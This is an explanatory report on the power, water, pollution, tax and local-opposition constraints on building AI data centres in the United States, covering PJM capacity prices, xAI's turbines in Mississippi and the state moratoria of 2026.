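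At 16 bits per parameter, one copy of the results is about 1.15 petabits of data. A link that carries 6 petabits a second would send it in 0.19 seconds, and the signal would take another 0.024 seconds to travel around the ring. The total is about 0.22 seconds, less than 5 percent of the time each step takes. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would finish no more than five days late.

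A 6-petabit link has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI put the fibre at $290 million and the switches at $120 million.

Companies have split training across data centres on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model with two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Nobody has shown that it works with 23 sites. More links mean more failures, and the cable would need permits in several states. Future training methods might also require more communication between chips than long-distance links could handle. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to link distant ones mainly for projects above 10 gigawatts.

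Distributed training avoids the need to find 10 gigawatts in one place, but it is less convincing as a way to avoid waiting for the grid. Epoch AI notes that connection requests above 200 megawatts take more than 55 months to process, and all 23 sites in its example are larger than that. They could avoid the queue only by drawing directly from neighbouring power plants, which the grid needs at peak times. To get power quickly, the sites would also need flexible connections or their own generators.

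Most AI computing is easier to spread out than this example. Chips in different states can answer users' requests without being synchronised, and many experiments fit on a single site. The final training run accounts for less than a quarter of labs' spending on research compute, so a shortage of very large sites limits only part of their work.

### Building abroad or in orbit

The Gulf states offer cheap energy, land and governments willing to invest in AI. In 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. The full campus would equal about a sixth of the world's AI power capacity at the end of 2025. American companies would still need government licences to export the chips, so developers who build there may wait less for power but take on a political risk.

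The 2026 war in Iran added a physical risk and brought a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil and gas. In April, Epoch AI judged that a prolonged crisis probably wouldn't derail the growth of compute, but could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. The disruption to investment could matter more than slower construction, because Gulf money also funds AI projects elsewhere. Developers can't move a finished data centre if war breaks out nearby, though they can choose another country for a planned one.

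Data centres in orbit would have almost constant sunlight and no grid queue, but they are very unlikely to relieve a power shortage in the next few years. They are still experimental. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100 chip in November 2025, and Google planned to launch two prototypes by early 2027. Cooling is a serious obstacle because a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. A flat panel at 27°C radiates at most about 920 watts per square metre from its two faces, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of radiators in addition to its solar panels.

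### Can money buy equipment that is sold out?

Contrary to Epoch AI, CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats electricity as the most binding constraint on American computing capacity. It focuses on "speed-to-power", or how soon a data centre can get electricity. If a factory has sold every turbine it can make before 2030, a higher bid in 2026 doesn't create another one. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* makes a similar point about transformers, reporting that lead times have risen from 24–30 months to four or five years. On-site plants can avoid some of the largest transformers, but they still need switchgear and smaller transformers.

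But a rich buyer can often get equipment that would otherwise have gone to someone else. Only about a fifth of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas customers are buying for data centres. The rest are mostly utilities and other traditional customers, so there are many buyers AI companies could outbid, unlike in the market for high-bandwidth memory.

Outbidding other buyers for turbines works better for one company than for the whole industry. The United States would have to add about 9 gigawatts of AI capacity a year to go from about 22 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 50 at the end of 2028. Supplying all of that with on-site turbines would take nearly half of GE Vernova's present worldwide output, not counting spares. Utilities would then wait longer for their own plants, and the grid would have less power for the next data centre. AI developers can move up the queue for existing production straight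 away by paying more, but increasing production takes years.

Power therefore limits AI growth, but less than the long grid queues suggest. The richest developers can probably keep building through the late 2020s by combining small gas units, flexible connections and the turbines they have already reserved. Smaller developers are more likely to have to wait. If demand keeps growing as fast as it has, even the richest could run short of power before new factories catch up.

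On-site power also gives opponents more to challenge, because the developer may need approval for a power plant and a pipeline as well as for the data centre. SpaceXAI faced a possible $6.1 million fine over the construction of its data centre in Mississippi, and a new legal dispute over gas turbines, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). A one-gigawatt site costs about that much every seven hours, so the fine alone would hardly discourage a developer in a hurry. A court order to switch off the turbines would be far more serious, because the site would lose about $20 million a day while idle.

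## Why do communities object to data centres, and are they right about the costs?

People who oppose a local data centre usually expect it to raise their electricity bills, strain their water supply, pollute the air, make noise and bring few jobs in return for large tax breaks. These complaints are better founded at some sites than at others. Data centres have raised bills in PJM's region since 2025, but they probably lowered rates slightly across the country in the decade before. Water is a problem mainly in dry places and for small utilities, and air pollution mainly where companies burn gas on site.

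### How one large customer changes everyone's rates

A new customer can lower everyone's electricity rates by sharing the fixed cost of power plants and wires. Suppose a utility sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, spends $80 million a year on plants and wires, and pays 4 cents in fuel for each kilowatt-hour. Its average cost is 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then starts buying 250 million kilowatt-hours a year.

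- If the existing plants and wires can supply it, the average cost falls to 10.4 cents.
- If the utility has to spend another $40 million a year on new ones, the average cost rises to 13.6 cents.
- If the data centre pays that $40 million itself, plus its own fuel, everyone else still pays 12 cents.

In a wholesale market, when supply is short, the price paid to every plant also rises, including those built decades ago, so customers pay more for electricity they were already using.

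PJM's capacity auctions, which pay power plants to be available at peak times, work this way. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion of the July 2026 auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centres, Utility Dive reported. For the last four auctions combined, the monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost to data centres, or 46 percent.

The monitor gets these figures by rerunning an auction with data centres removed from the demand forecast. For 2025/26, removing all of them cut the cost by $9.3 billion, or 64 percent, according to *Are AI Datacenters Increasing Electric Bills for American Households?* (Mahesh, Eliahou Ontiveros and Pandey, 2026). Removing only those not yet running cut it by $7.7 billion. Customers were therefore paying mostly for data centres that PJM expected to open, some of which may never do so.

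Mahesh and colleagues estimate that higher capacity prices add $25 to $30 a month to the average household bill in PJM's region, compared with two years earlier. They assume that a household uses 880 kilowatt-hours a month and that its peak use is 2.5 times its average. On the same assumptions, July's price comes to about $30 a month, and the 38 percent share that the monitor attributes to data centres would be about $11 of that.

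Utility Dive reported that the wholesale cost of power in PJM's region rose from $43.5 billion in 2024 to $67 billion in 2025, and that capacity costs rose 262 percent to make up about 16 percent of the 2025 total. These figures imply that capacity accounted for only roughly a third of the increase.

### Is PJM's own modelling to blame?

SemiAnalysis, the research firm that also disputes the estimates of delayed data centres, blames a modelling error by PJM for costing customers about $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, including $6.7 billion in the 2025/26 auction. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. They argue that PJM undercounts its existing plants by about 4 gigawatts because it ignores the extra output of gas turbines in cold air and improvements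 made since a severe winter storm in 2022.

The two explanations overlap. For 2025/26, the monitor's $9.3 billion and SemiAnalysis's $6.7 billion add up to $16 billion, more than the auction's total cost. Each figure estimates how much cheaper the auction would have been if one thing had changed. When supply is very tight, either less demand or more supply would lower the price sharply, so data centres and PJM's modelling could both have raised it.

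New Jersey's utility regulator, which doesn't sell forecasts, took a view closer to the monitor's. In *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), it called data centres the primary driver of the current risk to supply, but it also blamed permits, scarce equipment and PJM's one-year price commitments for the lack of new plants. Average electricity bills in the state rose by 17 to 20 percent in 2025.

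### Bills outside PJM

Across the US, however, states where electricity demand grew tended to have smaller price rises up to 2024, according to a 2025 study by Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The consultancy E3 notes in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) that the laboratory's recent work found an exception in PJM's region.

Such a comparison can mislead, because developers may choose states where they expect electricity to stay cheap. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) tried to avoid this problem by using the 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Fibre-optic cables often follow those highways and attract data centres, but the plan should have little direct effect on today's electricity prices once the analysis allows for population and income. They found that doubling a state's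 data-centre capacity lowered residential rates by roughly 4 percent, and that data-centre growth between 2019 and 2024 lowered the average customer's rates by about 6 percent.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the highway plan only weakly predicts data-centre growth. Watten works at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electricity companies. The bigger limitation is that the data end in 2024, before the ninefold rise in PJM's capacity price reached bills in June 2025. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse their result. The finding is good evidence that data centres don't always raise rates, but we can't infer much from it about the present building boom.

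Power prices in Texas have been roughly stable for three years despite a similar boom. Mahesh and colleagues credit the stability to a market without capacity auctions. But prices may rise as more data centres open. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled what would happen if all 371 data-centre projects announced in the state opened by 2030, adding 38.9 gigawatts. Using 2023 weather, they found that households would pay 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or about $16 more a month for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours.

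About two thirds of the increase comes from higher wholesale prices and the rest from new transmission. Many of the announced projects will probably never open, but with only a quarter of the new demand, the wholesale part of the increase would still be 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents for all of it. Building gas plants beside the data centres cuts the total increase from 1.64 to 0.92 cents, but exposes people who live nearby to the exhaust.

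The industry says it will pay its own way, and in March 2026 seven large technology companies signed a pledge at the White House to protect other customers from the cost of data centres. The pledge is hard to carry out under PJM's rules, which spread the cost of new plants over all customers. Other American markets make large users sign supply contracts that repay the cost of new generation, according to the credit-rating agency Moody's (Fortune, 2026). Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, wants data centres to contract for their own power or buy it in a separate auction. Until something like that happens, households in PJM's region have good reason to complain.

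### Water: the hottest days matter most

Evaporative cooling removes heat by evaporating some of the cooling water. The operator has to replace the lost water and flush out the minerals left behind. A closed-loop system recirculates the same liquid past the chips. If fans then cool that liquid with outside air, the site uses very little water but more electricity. Some sites combine a closed loop around the chips with evaporative cooling outdoors, so readers of a planning application can't tell from the term "closed-loop" how much water the site will need.

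A data centre's water use depends heavily on its type of cooling. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) gives an American average of about 0.36 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing in 2023, while an estimate for AI data centres is 1.8 litres. At full load, a site with 100 megawatts of IT power would use about 230,000 gallons a day at the lower rate and 1.1 million at the higher one.

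Cooley and Shimabuku of the Pacific Institute, a water research organisation, also collected figures for 65 actual sites. The table compares them with average use at other large buildings.

| User | Gallons a day |
|---|---|
| Large office building | 18,000 |
| Large hospital | 74,000 |
| Data centre, median | 121,000 |
| Data centre, average | 436,000 |
| Data centre, highest | 3,900,000 |

Industry representatives often reply that most data centres use no more water than a large office building, citing a 2024 report by Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which reviews state programmes for the legislature. That may be true of Virginia, but 91 percent of the 65 sites used more water than the average office building. The comparison is imperfect because the office figures date from 2012 and most of the 65 sites belong to very large companies, though those companies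 are also building most of the new capacity.

A local utility has to size its pipes and treatment plant for the day of highest water use, so its main problem is peak demand, which yearly averages don't show. A data centre's peak use can be 3 to 30 times its average, while a hospital's is usually less than 3 times. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large site with evaporative cooling can often take over 1 million gallons on a hot day, and that some planned sites may take 8 million. At about 80 gallons per person, 1 million gallons is the daily household use of a town of about 12,000 people.

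Data centres use a very small share of the United States' water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that they consumed about 17 billion gallons on site in 2023, less than the country takes from its rivers, lakes and aquifers in two hours. Generating their electricity and making their chips uses several times as much, but often in another river basin.

Data centres use a small share of national water, but they can still strain supplies in a dry basin. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Bloomberg analysis that found that two thirds of the data centres built or planned since 2022 are in areas of high water stress. A typical data centre also evaporates about 74 percent of the water it takes, compared with an average of 12 percent for public supplies, so less flows back for others to use. Dry cooling can solve most of this problem, but it uses more electricity. To judge whether a site will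 strain its supply, a community can ask for the site's peak-day water use and type of cooling.

### The gas turbines of Memphis and Southaven

The best-known air pollution dispute began in Memphis, Tennessee, with the gas turbines that xAI (now SpaceXAI) installed at its Colossus 1 data centre. Such turbines emit fine particles, formaldehyde and nitrogen oxides, which help to form ozone. Environmental lawyers counted up to 35 turbines at the site in 2025. That July, the county health department permitted 15.

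Measurements conflict on how much the turbines affected Memphis's air. University of Tennessee researchers found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site rose by 79 percent. Tests that the city commissioned over two days in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they didn't measure ozone. Two days of readings can easily miss a day of heavy pollution, and a high peak doesn't by itself show how much pollution residents breathed over a year, so neither result establishes how much the turbines harmed anyone's health.

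xAI then did the same across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where it installed 27 turbines between August and December 2025 to power Colossus 2, according to a federal complaint by the civil rights organisation NAACP (2026). Rozier's *NAACP sues xAI over data center turbines in Southaven* reports that Mississippi had told xAI it didn't need an air permit because the turbines were "temporary" and "mobile". The Environmental Protection Agency later ruled that such turbines do need permits. Nearly two weeks after the ruling, thermal images from a drone showed unpermitted turbines still running, according to Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP.

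The lawsuit has survived two attempts to end it. On 19 October 2026, Judge Debra Brown rejected the Justice Department's argument that private groups couldn't constitutionally bring such a case (Jones, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*, 2026). On 30 October, she refused xAI's request to dismiss the case and found that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Denies xAI Motion to Dismiss NAACP Clean Air Act Lawsuit*, 2026). She has not decided whether xAI broke the law, but the second ruling undermines the state's reason for not requiring a permit.

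The plaintiffs allege that the plant emits over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. Nobody has established those amounts in court. The American Lung Association gave the surrounding county an F for ozone in 2026, based on readings from 2022 to 2024. The turbines arrived after those readings, so they can't have caused the grade, but any extra pollution would reach people who already breathed bad air.

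Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, defends the plant, writing that xAI's $20 billion investment would create thousands of jobs and keep rates from rising for other customers, according to DeSoto County News. The claim about rates is plausible, since a company that generates its own power leaves more on the grid for others. But all of the utility's customers share that benefit, while the pollution mostly affects the plant's neighbours.

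The case may end too late to make much difference to the temporary turbines. The NAACP asked for an order to stop them in May, and xAI expects to finish a permanent plant in early 2027. The state approved 41 turbines for the plant in March, but the NAACP and local groups have appealed the permit. The lawsuit seeks up to $124,400 for each day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). Even if a court applied that penalty to each of the 27 turbines separately, the total would be $3.4 million a day, far less than the site would lose by standing idle.

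### Noise

Data centres make noise day and night, mainly from cooling fans and, at some sites, turbines. Residents may hear a hum indoors, because low-frequency sound passes through walls more easily than high-pitched sound. JLARC found that the noise in Virginia was rarely loud enough to damage hearing or break local limits, but that the constant noise bothered some people nearby. Many of those limits target short, loud noise, so they are a poor guide to annoyance. In Southaven, an NAACP official called the turbines noisy, according to Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*.

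Companies can reduce noise by using quieter fans, installing sound barriers and building farther from homes. These measures cost little compared with the chips, and noise is harder to fix once a site is built, so a county can reasonably require them before construction starts.

### Tax breaks, jobs and the county that gained

Many states exempt data centres from sales tax on their equipment. The chips are expensive and owners replace them every few years, so the lost revenue can grow very fast. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate subsidies, reported in 2025 that Texas had raised its estimate of that year's lost revenue from $130 million to $1 billion in less than two years.

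In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt site holds about $24 billion of computing hardware. Texas has a 6.25 percent state sales tax, so a full exemption saves the owner $1.5 billion each time they replace the hardware, or an average of $300 million a year if they replace it every five years. The state wouldn't collect all of that without the exemption, since some developers would build elsewhere.

Data centres provide few permanent jobs in return. JLARC found that a typical 250,000-square-foot building in Virginia employs about 50 people full time, though around 1,500 may work there at the height of construction. Even if a gigawatt campus had 500 permanent staff, the exemption in the example above would cost $600,000 a year per worker. Politicians who promise thousands of jobs are usually counting construction workers, whose jobs end when construction does.

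Local governments can benefit much more than states because they tax the property. In Loudoun County, Virginia, the world's largest cluster of data centres supplied about 38 percent of general-fund revenue in 2025. The county cut its property tax rate from $1.205 per $100 of value in 2013 to $0.805 in 2025. Rising house prices explain part of that cut, but few counties could have lowered rates so far without another large source of revenue.

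Loudoun's experience is hard to copy. The county taxes the computers as well as the buildings, and it has hundreds of data centres, so one company's departure wouldn't ruin its budget. A rural county that waives most of its property tax to attract a single campus takes on much of the disruption without the same revenue. The complaint about jobs is mostly right, but whether the complaint about taxes is right depends on the deal local officials sign.

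### Is the opposition about local harm or about AI?

Roughly 70 percent of Americans oppose having a data centre near them, according to a 2026 Gallup poll cited by Watten and colleagues. Americans are also wary of AI itself. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned.

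These polls can't show whether one attitude causes the other. Someone may oppose a data centre because of AI, or because they would oppose any large industrial building nearby. Campaigners' accounts suggest that local costs matter more. Jamil Davis, who canvassed voters in northern Florida before the November 2026 elections, said people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Google searches about electricity prices were already about eight times their historical average in March 2026 (USAFacts, 2026, *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill?*).

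Mahoney traces much of the national movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups objected to the lack of public oversight as well as the pollution. Their dispute is also about who decides what is built near their homes, so a company could meet every pollution limit and still face that objection.

Distrust of AI probably makes local complaints harder to settle. A town may accept noise or higher water use from a hospital because residents can see what they get in return, but they can use a chatbot without having its data centre next door. Developers can answer many practical objections by paying for their own power, choosing dry cooling and agreeing to binding limits on noise, but they can't offer much to people who don't want AI to grow at all. After Southaven, residents elsewhere also have reason to ask that developers get permits before the turbines arrive.

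## How much building has local opposition stopped?

Local opposition has blocked or delayed American data-centre projects nominally worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but it has probably reduced the country's capacity by only a few gigawatts so far. Most of the affected projects are only delayed. Some have been revived at nearby sites, and others would never have opened anyway. The losses could grow much larger if bans spread from towns to the states where companies build the most.

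### Who can refuse a data centre

A developer needs several approvals and can be refused any of them. Local authorities make most of these decisions, so even a supportive White House has limited control over them, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*.

| Approval | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Annexation, which brings land inside a city's limits | City or town council | Wake County, North Carolina: developer withdrew a 250-megawatt proposal |
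| Rezoning, which changes what an owner may build | Planning commission advises; elected council or county board votes | Powhatan County, Virginia: 300-megawatt campus passed by 3 votes to 2 |
| Water supply | City utility or state agency | Fort Worth, Texas: campus must still meet city water rules |
| Air permit for turbines and generators | State or local environmental agency | New York: state paused environmental permits for large sites |
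| Power plants, lines and electricity rates | State utility commission | Georgia: voters elect the five commissioners |
| Referendum or recall | Voters | Cascade Locks, Oregon: voters recalled two port officials, and the new board cancelled the project |

Many projects run into trouble when they need rezoning. A planning commission's vote is usually only advice. Fort Worth's zoning commission narrowly opposed a $750 million campus in July 2024, and the city council approved it two months later. If the zoning already allows a data centre, officials mainly check the plans against existing rules and have much less room to refuse. But they can change those rules, as Peculiar, Missouri, did in October 2024 when it removed data centres from its zoning ordinance, ending a $1.5 billion proposal.

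Developers also withdraw before anyone votes. The company in Wake County blamed changes to the zoning rules, but residents had also protested about water, air quality and costs (Rogelberg, 2026, *Data center hate is snowballing*). Even an approval may not last. In Warrenton, Virginia, voters removed every council member who had supported Amazon's data centre.

### What the trackers count

The best-known figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of 10a Labs, which provides research to AI and technology companies. Data Center Watch uses language models and human analysts to compile its reports, according to Exponent (2025). It counts a project as "blocked" if officials refused it or the developer withdrew it because of opposition, and as "delayed" if it has missed its original timetable but the developer is still seeking approval.

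*Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports a second count, by Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct. This count covers only projects that opposition stopped.

| Period | Tracker | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to March 2025 | Data Center Watch | 16 | $64 billion |
| April–June 2025 | Data Center Watch | 20 | $98 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
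| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | 16 | $64 billion (stopped only) |

The total for the first quarter of 2026 came close to that for all of 2025, which Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* puts at $156 billion or more. The second-quarter total was much smaller but still large. Relae counted 16 cancelled projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and used zoning to exclude four, and that developers withdrew the other five.

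The two $64 billion figures in the table match only by coincidence. In August 2026, McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* still valued blocked and delayed projects at $64 billion, though Data Center Watch had counted twice that in one quarter. The original figure covers a longer period than the research dates of May 2024 to March 2025 suggest. It includes a project in Oregon that ended in July 2023 and one in Virginia that officials first deferred in 2022.

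Adding up the quarterly figures could count the same project more than once if it stays delayed. Outsiders can't check for this because Data Center Watch sells its recent project-level data instead of publishing it. It also has a commercial interest in the subject, because developers have more reason to buy reports on political risk when the risk looks high.

The number of opposition groups is even less reliable. Data Center Watch counted 396 at the end of 2025, 833 in 49 states three months later, and 843 in the next quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Because the count doubled and then barely changed, the increase may partly reflect a wider search. The first report covered only 28 states, and it also counted groups that fight new power plants or campaign for higher taxes on data centres.

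The counts also don't show what share of all projects opposition stops. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* found that 66 percent of the protested projects it tracked were blocked or delayed, but that figure excludes projects that nobody opposed.

Opposition may not have caused every delay. Data Center Watch warns that blaming opposition alone is too simple, because projects also depend on power, regulation and the market. For example, protests may not further delay a project that is already waiting for a transformer.

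Other omissions make the counts too low. Some projects have no published value, and the trackers can't count a site that a developer quietly dropped from its shortlist after a neighbouring town passed a ban.

### Do refused projects come back?

The first Data Center Watch report names six blocked projects with a combined value of $17.8 billion. A $14 billion campus in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, accounts for almost four fifths of that total. Its developer, Tract, withdrew in May 2024 after residents opposed the rezoning. Three months later, Tract announced a similar project elsewhere in the Buckeye area, with the mayor's support.

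Data Center Watch treats a new proposal nearby as a separate project, so the original $14 billion still counts as blocked. This method is reasonable for measuring local resistance but poor for measuring lost computing capacity.

A second project returned in a smaller form. DC Blox withdrew its proposal for a $500 million, 195,000-square-foot data centre near Richmond, Virginia. It then proposed a 65,000-square-foot building farther from homes, on a part of the same site that needed no rezoning.

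The other four projects were worth $3.3 billion, about 5 percent of the headline figure. This doesn't mean that developers replace 95 percent of what they lose, because newly announced projects may not be built and a single Arizona campus makes up most of the total. Most of the $64 billion was also still undecided. More than half of the delayed value belonged to the Digital Gateway, a $24.7 billion development in Prince William County, Virginia, which opponents were fighting in court. But the campuses in Fort Worth and Powhatan County still counted as delayed even though they had won their main votes by March 2025.

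Moving a project nearby is getting harder because towns now act before a developer arrives. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes several cases. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year ban on new projects after Google proposed a data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause because developers had approached its neighbours. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, adopted an 18-month pause, and Independence County, Arkansas, banned new data centres through 2031, citing its water supply.

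More than 100 local governments had passed bans or restrictions on data centres by August 2026, according to McGuireWoods. The United States has over 3,000 counties and about 19,000 cities and towns, so developers still have many other places to try. But far fewer places have a large site, a gas pipeline and spare transmission capacity, so a ban in one of those matters more.

### Turning $130 billion into gigawatts

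Dividing the value of the projects disrupted in early 2026 by the cost of a gigawatt gives their capacity in gigawatts. The result depends heavily on whether the announced values include the chips. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt costs about $38 billion for a complete site and $14 billion without the computing hardware.

Two of Data Center Watch's cases suggest that many announced costs exclude the chips. The Powhatan County campus was to cost $3 billion for 300 megawatts and the original DC Blox project $500 million for 50 megawatts, which is $10 billion per gigawatt in both cases. Companies like these usually rent the building to a tenant, who buys the computers.

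The amount under construction is harder to estimate. Leodex's *Texas ends data center subsidies, demands grid infrastructure funding* puts it at 6.5 gigawatts in Texas, about a fifth of the national total, which implies roughly 32 gigawatts nationwide. Leodex is not a strong source, so the percentages below are rough.

Blocked projects made up $18 billion of the first $64 billion. techyes' *Ai data center opposition* reports that $24.2 billion of projects were blocked and $73.7 billion delayed in the second quarter of 2025. About 26 percent of the two totals combined was blocked. If the same share applied in early 2026, about $34 billion of the $130 billion was blocked.

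| What the announced value covers | Cost per gigawatt | Blocked or delayed | Share of capacity under construction | Blocked only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site, including chips | $38 billion | 3.4 GW | 11% | 0.9 GW |
| Everything except computing hardware | $14 billion | 9.3 GW | 29% | 2.4 GW |
| Same cost as Powhatan County | $10 billion | 13 GW | 40% | 3.4 GW |

Leaving out the chips therefore makes the disruption look almost three times as large in gigawatts. The true figure is probably between those in the first two rows or near the second, because the total includes both rented buildings and sites that technology companies would equip themselves.

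Many of these projects would never have opened even without opposition. In Texas, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, developers have asked to connect about 474 gigawatts to the grid, more than five times its record peak demand, so most of those requests can't turn into data centres.

If half of the 2.4 gigawatts in the middle row would never have opened even without local opposition, and developers rebuild half of the rest elsewhere, the loss for the quarter is 0.6 gigawatts. At that rate, the loss over a year would be 2.4 gigawatts, about 27% of the 9 gigawatts a year that American AI companies would need to add to reach 50 gigawatts by the end of 2028. Nobody has measured either share, but the example shows that the actual loss could be much smaller than the headline figure and still matter.

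Relae's count suggests that outright refusals may be growing. The $64 billion it counted for the third quarter corresponds to 1.7 gigawatts if that sum includes chips, or 4.6 if it doesn't, nearly double the estimate for blocked projects in the first quarter. That estimate comes from a different tracker with different methods, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the year-on-year rise in Relae's own count.

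Most refusals come before construction starts. A large data centre takes one to three years to build, so a project that a county rejected in 2026 would have added most of its capacity in 2028 or later. The largest sites can therefore keep opening roughly on schedule even as opposition gets much stronger.

### Pauses for whole states

A statewide ban is harder to avoid than a local one, and state politicians have become much more interested in the idea. According to a memo from the North Dakota Legislature, 15 states had moratorium bills in the 2025–26 sessions. Legislators in 46 states filed about 200 data-centre bills in 2026, and 16 states had enacted 30 laws by the time most legislatures finished their first session, according to ION Analytics' *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs* (2026). Most of the bills filed concern costs, water or tax breaks.

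The bills differ widely in which data centres they would affect. The Rockefeller Institute lists thresholds from 1 megawatt in Virginia, which would cover many ordinary data centres, to 50 megawatts in South Dakota.

Maine nearly enacted the first statewide ban, which would have stopped new data centres of 20 megawatts or more until 2027. The bill passed both chambers, although Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* describes the state as one House vote short of a ban. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill in April 2026, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*. The veto may only have postponed the ban, since Mills's elected successor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause.

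New York became the first state to pause permits for large data centres on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a halt of up to one year in state environmental permits for those of 50 megawatts or more. The state will use the pause to write common environmental standards for them, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). By May, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to New York's grid, according to the law firm Linklaters. That is a small fraction of the requests in Texas, and none of the five largest AI sites is in New York.

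In Texas, which matters much more, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit on 3 August of every data centre seeking a connection to the state's main grid. He said that no project could move forward until the audit was finished (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). Projects that fail to meet the regulators' requirements will not get a connection. The order could delay serious developers, but it could also help them later by clearing out speculative requests.

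The November 2026 elections increased the risk of longer pauses. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, also wants a pause, and Democrats won control of the state's utility commission. Voters had many other reasons for their choices, and campaign promises may not become law. But if both states stopped approving new sites, developers would lose two of the places they now turn to when other places refuse them.

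### What the 41 local votes changed

On 3 November, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to a Ballotpedia count cited in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped projects. Mahoney reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

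These measures differ in legal force. A rezoning vote decides whether a data centre can be built on one piece of land. A measure that only expresses opposition puts pressure on officials but doesn't bind them. A charter amendment is the strongest, because a charter is a city's basic law and the council can't override it with an ordinary vote.

Ten Ohio cities and villages approved charter amendments backed by the campaign group Conserve Ohio. In Trenton, about 80 percent of voters supported a ban on data centres that need more than 25 megawatts. The ban allows small data centres but rules out any large AI site. It applies only within the city, so a developer that doesn't yet have a site can look just outside the boundary.

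### Can developers overturn a ban in court?

The Trenton ban also affected a project already under way. The property company Prologis is building a 250-megawatt data centre there, ten times the permitted demand. On 12 November, it sued the city in federal court, arguing that the amendment is unconstitutional and can't apply to a project with permits and substantial construction. Lawyers for local taxpayers disagree (Nissley, 2026, *Developer sues Trenton over voter-approved data center ban*).

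Prologis relies on vested rights, a doctrine that often lets an owner finish a project despite a rule change if it had a valid permit and spent heavily relying on it. Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* reports that other developers argue more broadly that moratoria violate their right to due process by singling them out. To win, they generally have to show that the ban took away a property right they already had, and the hope of getting a permit later is a much weaker basis for a claim.

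Data-centre moratoriums can be difficult to challenge in court. In an early ruling, a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's suit, partly because the company was inconsistent about which property interest it was claiming, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The developer can file again. In 2002, the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe didn't automatically count as taking the owners' property.

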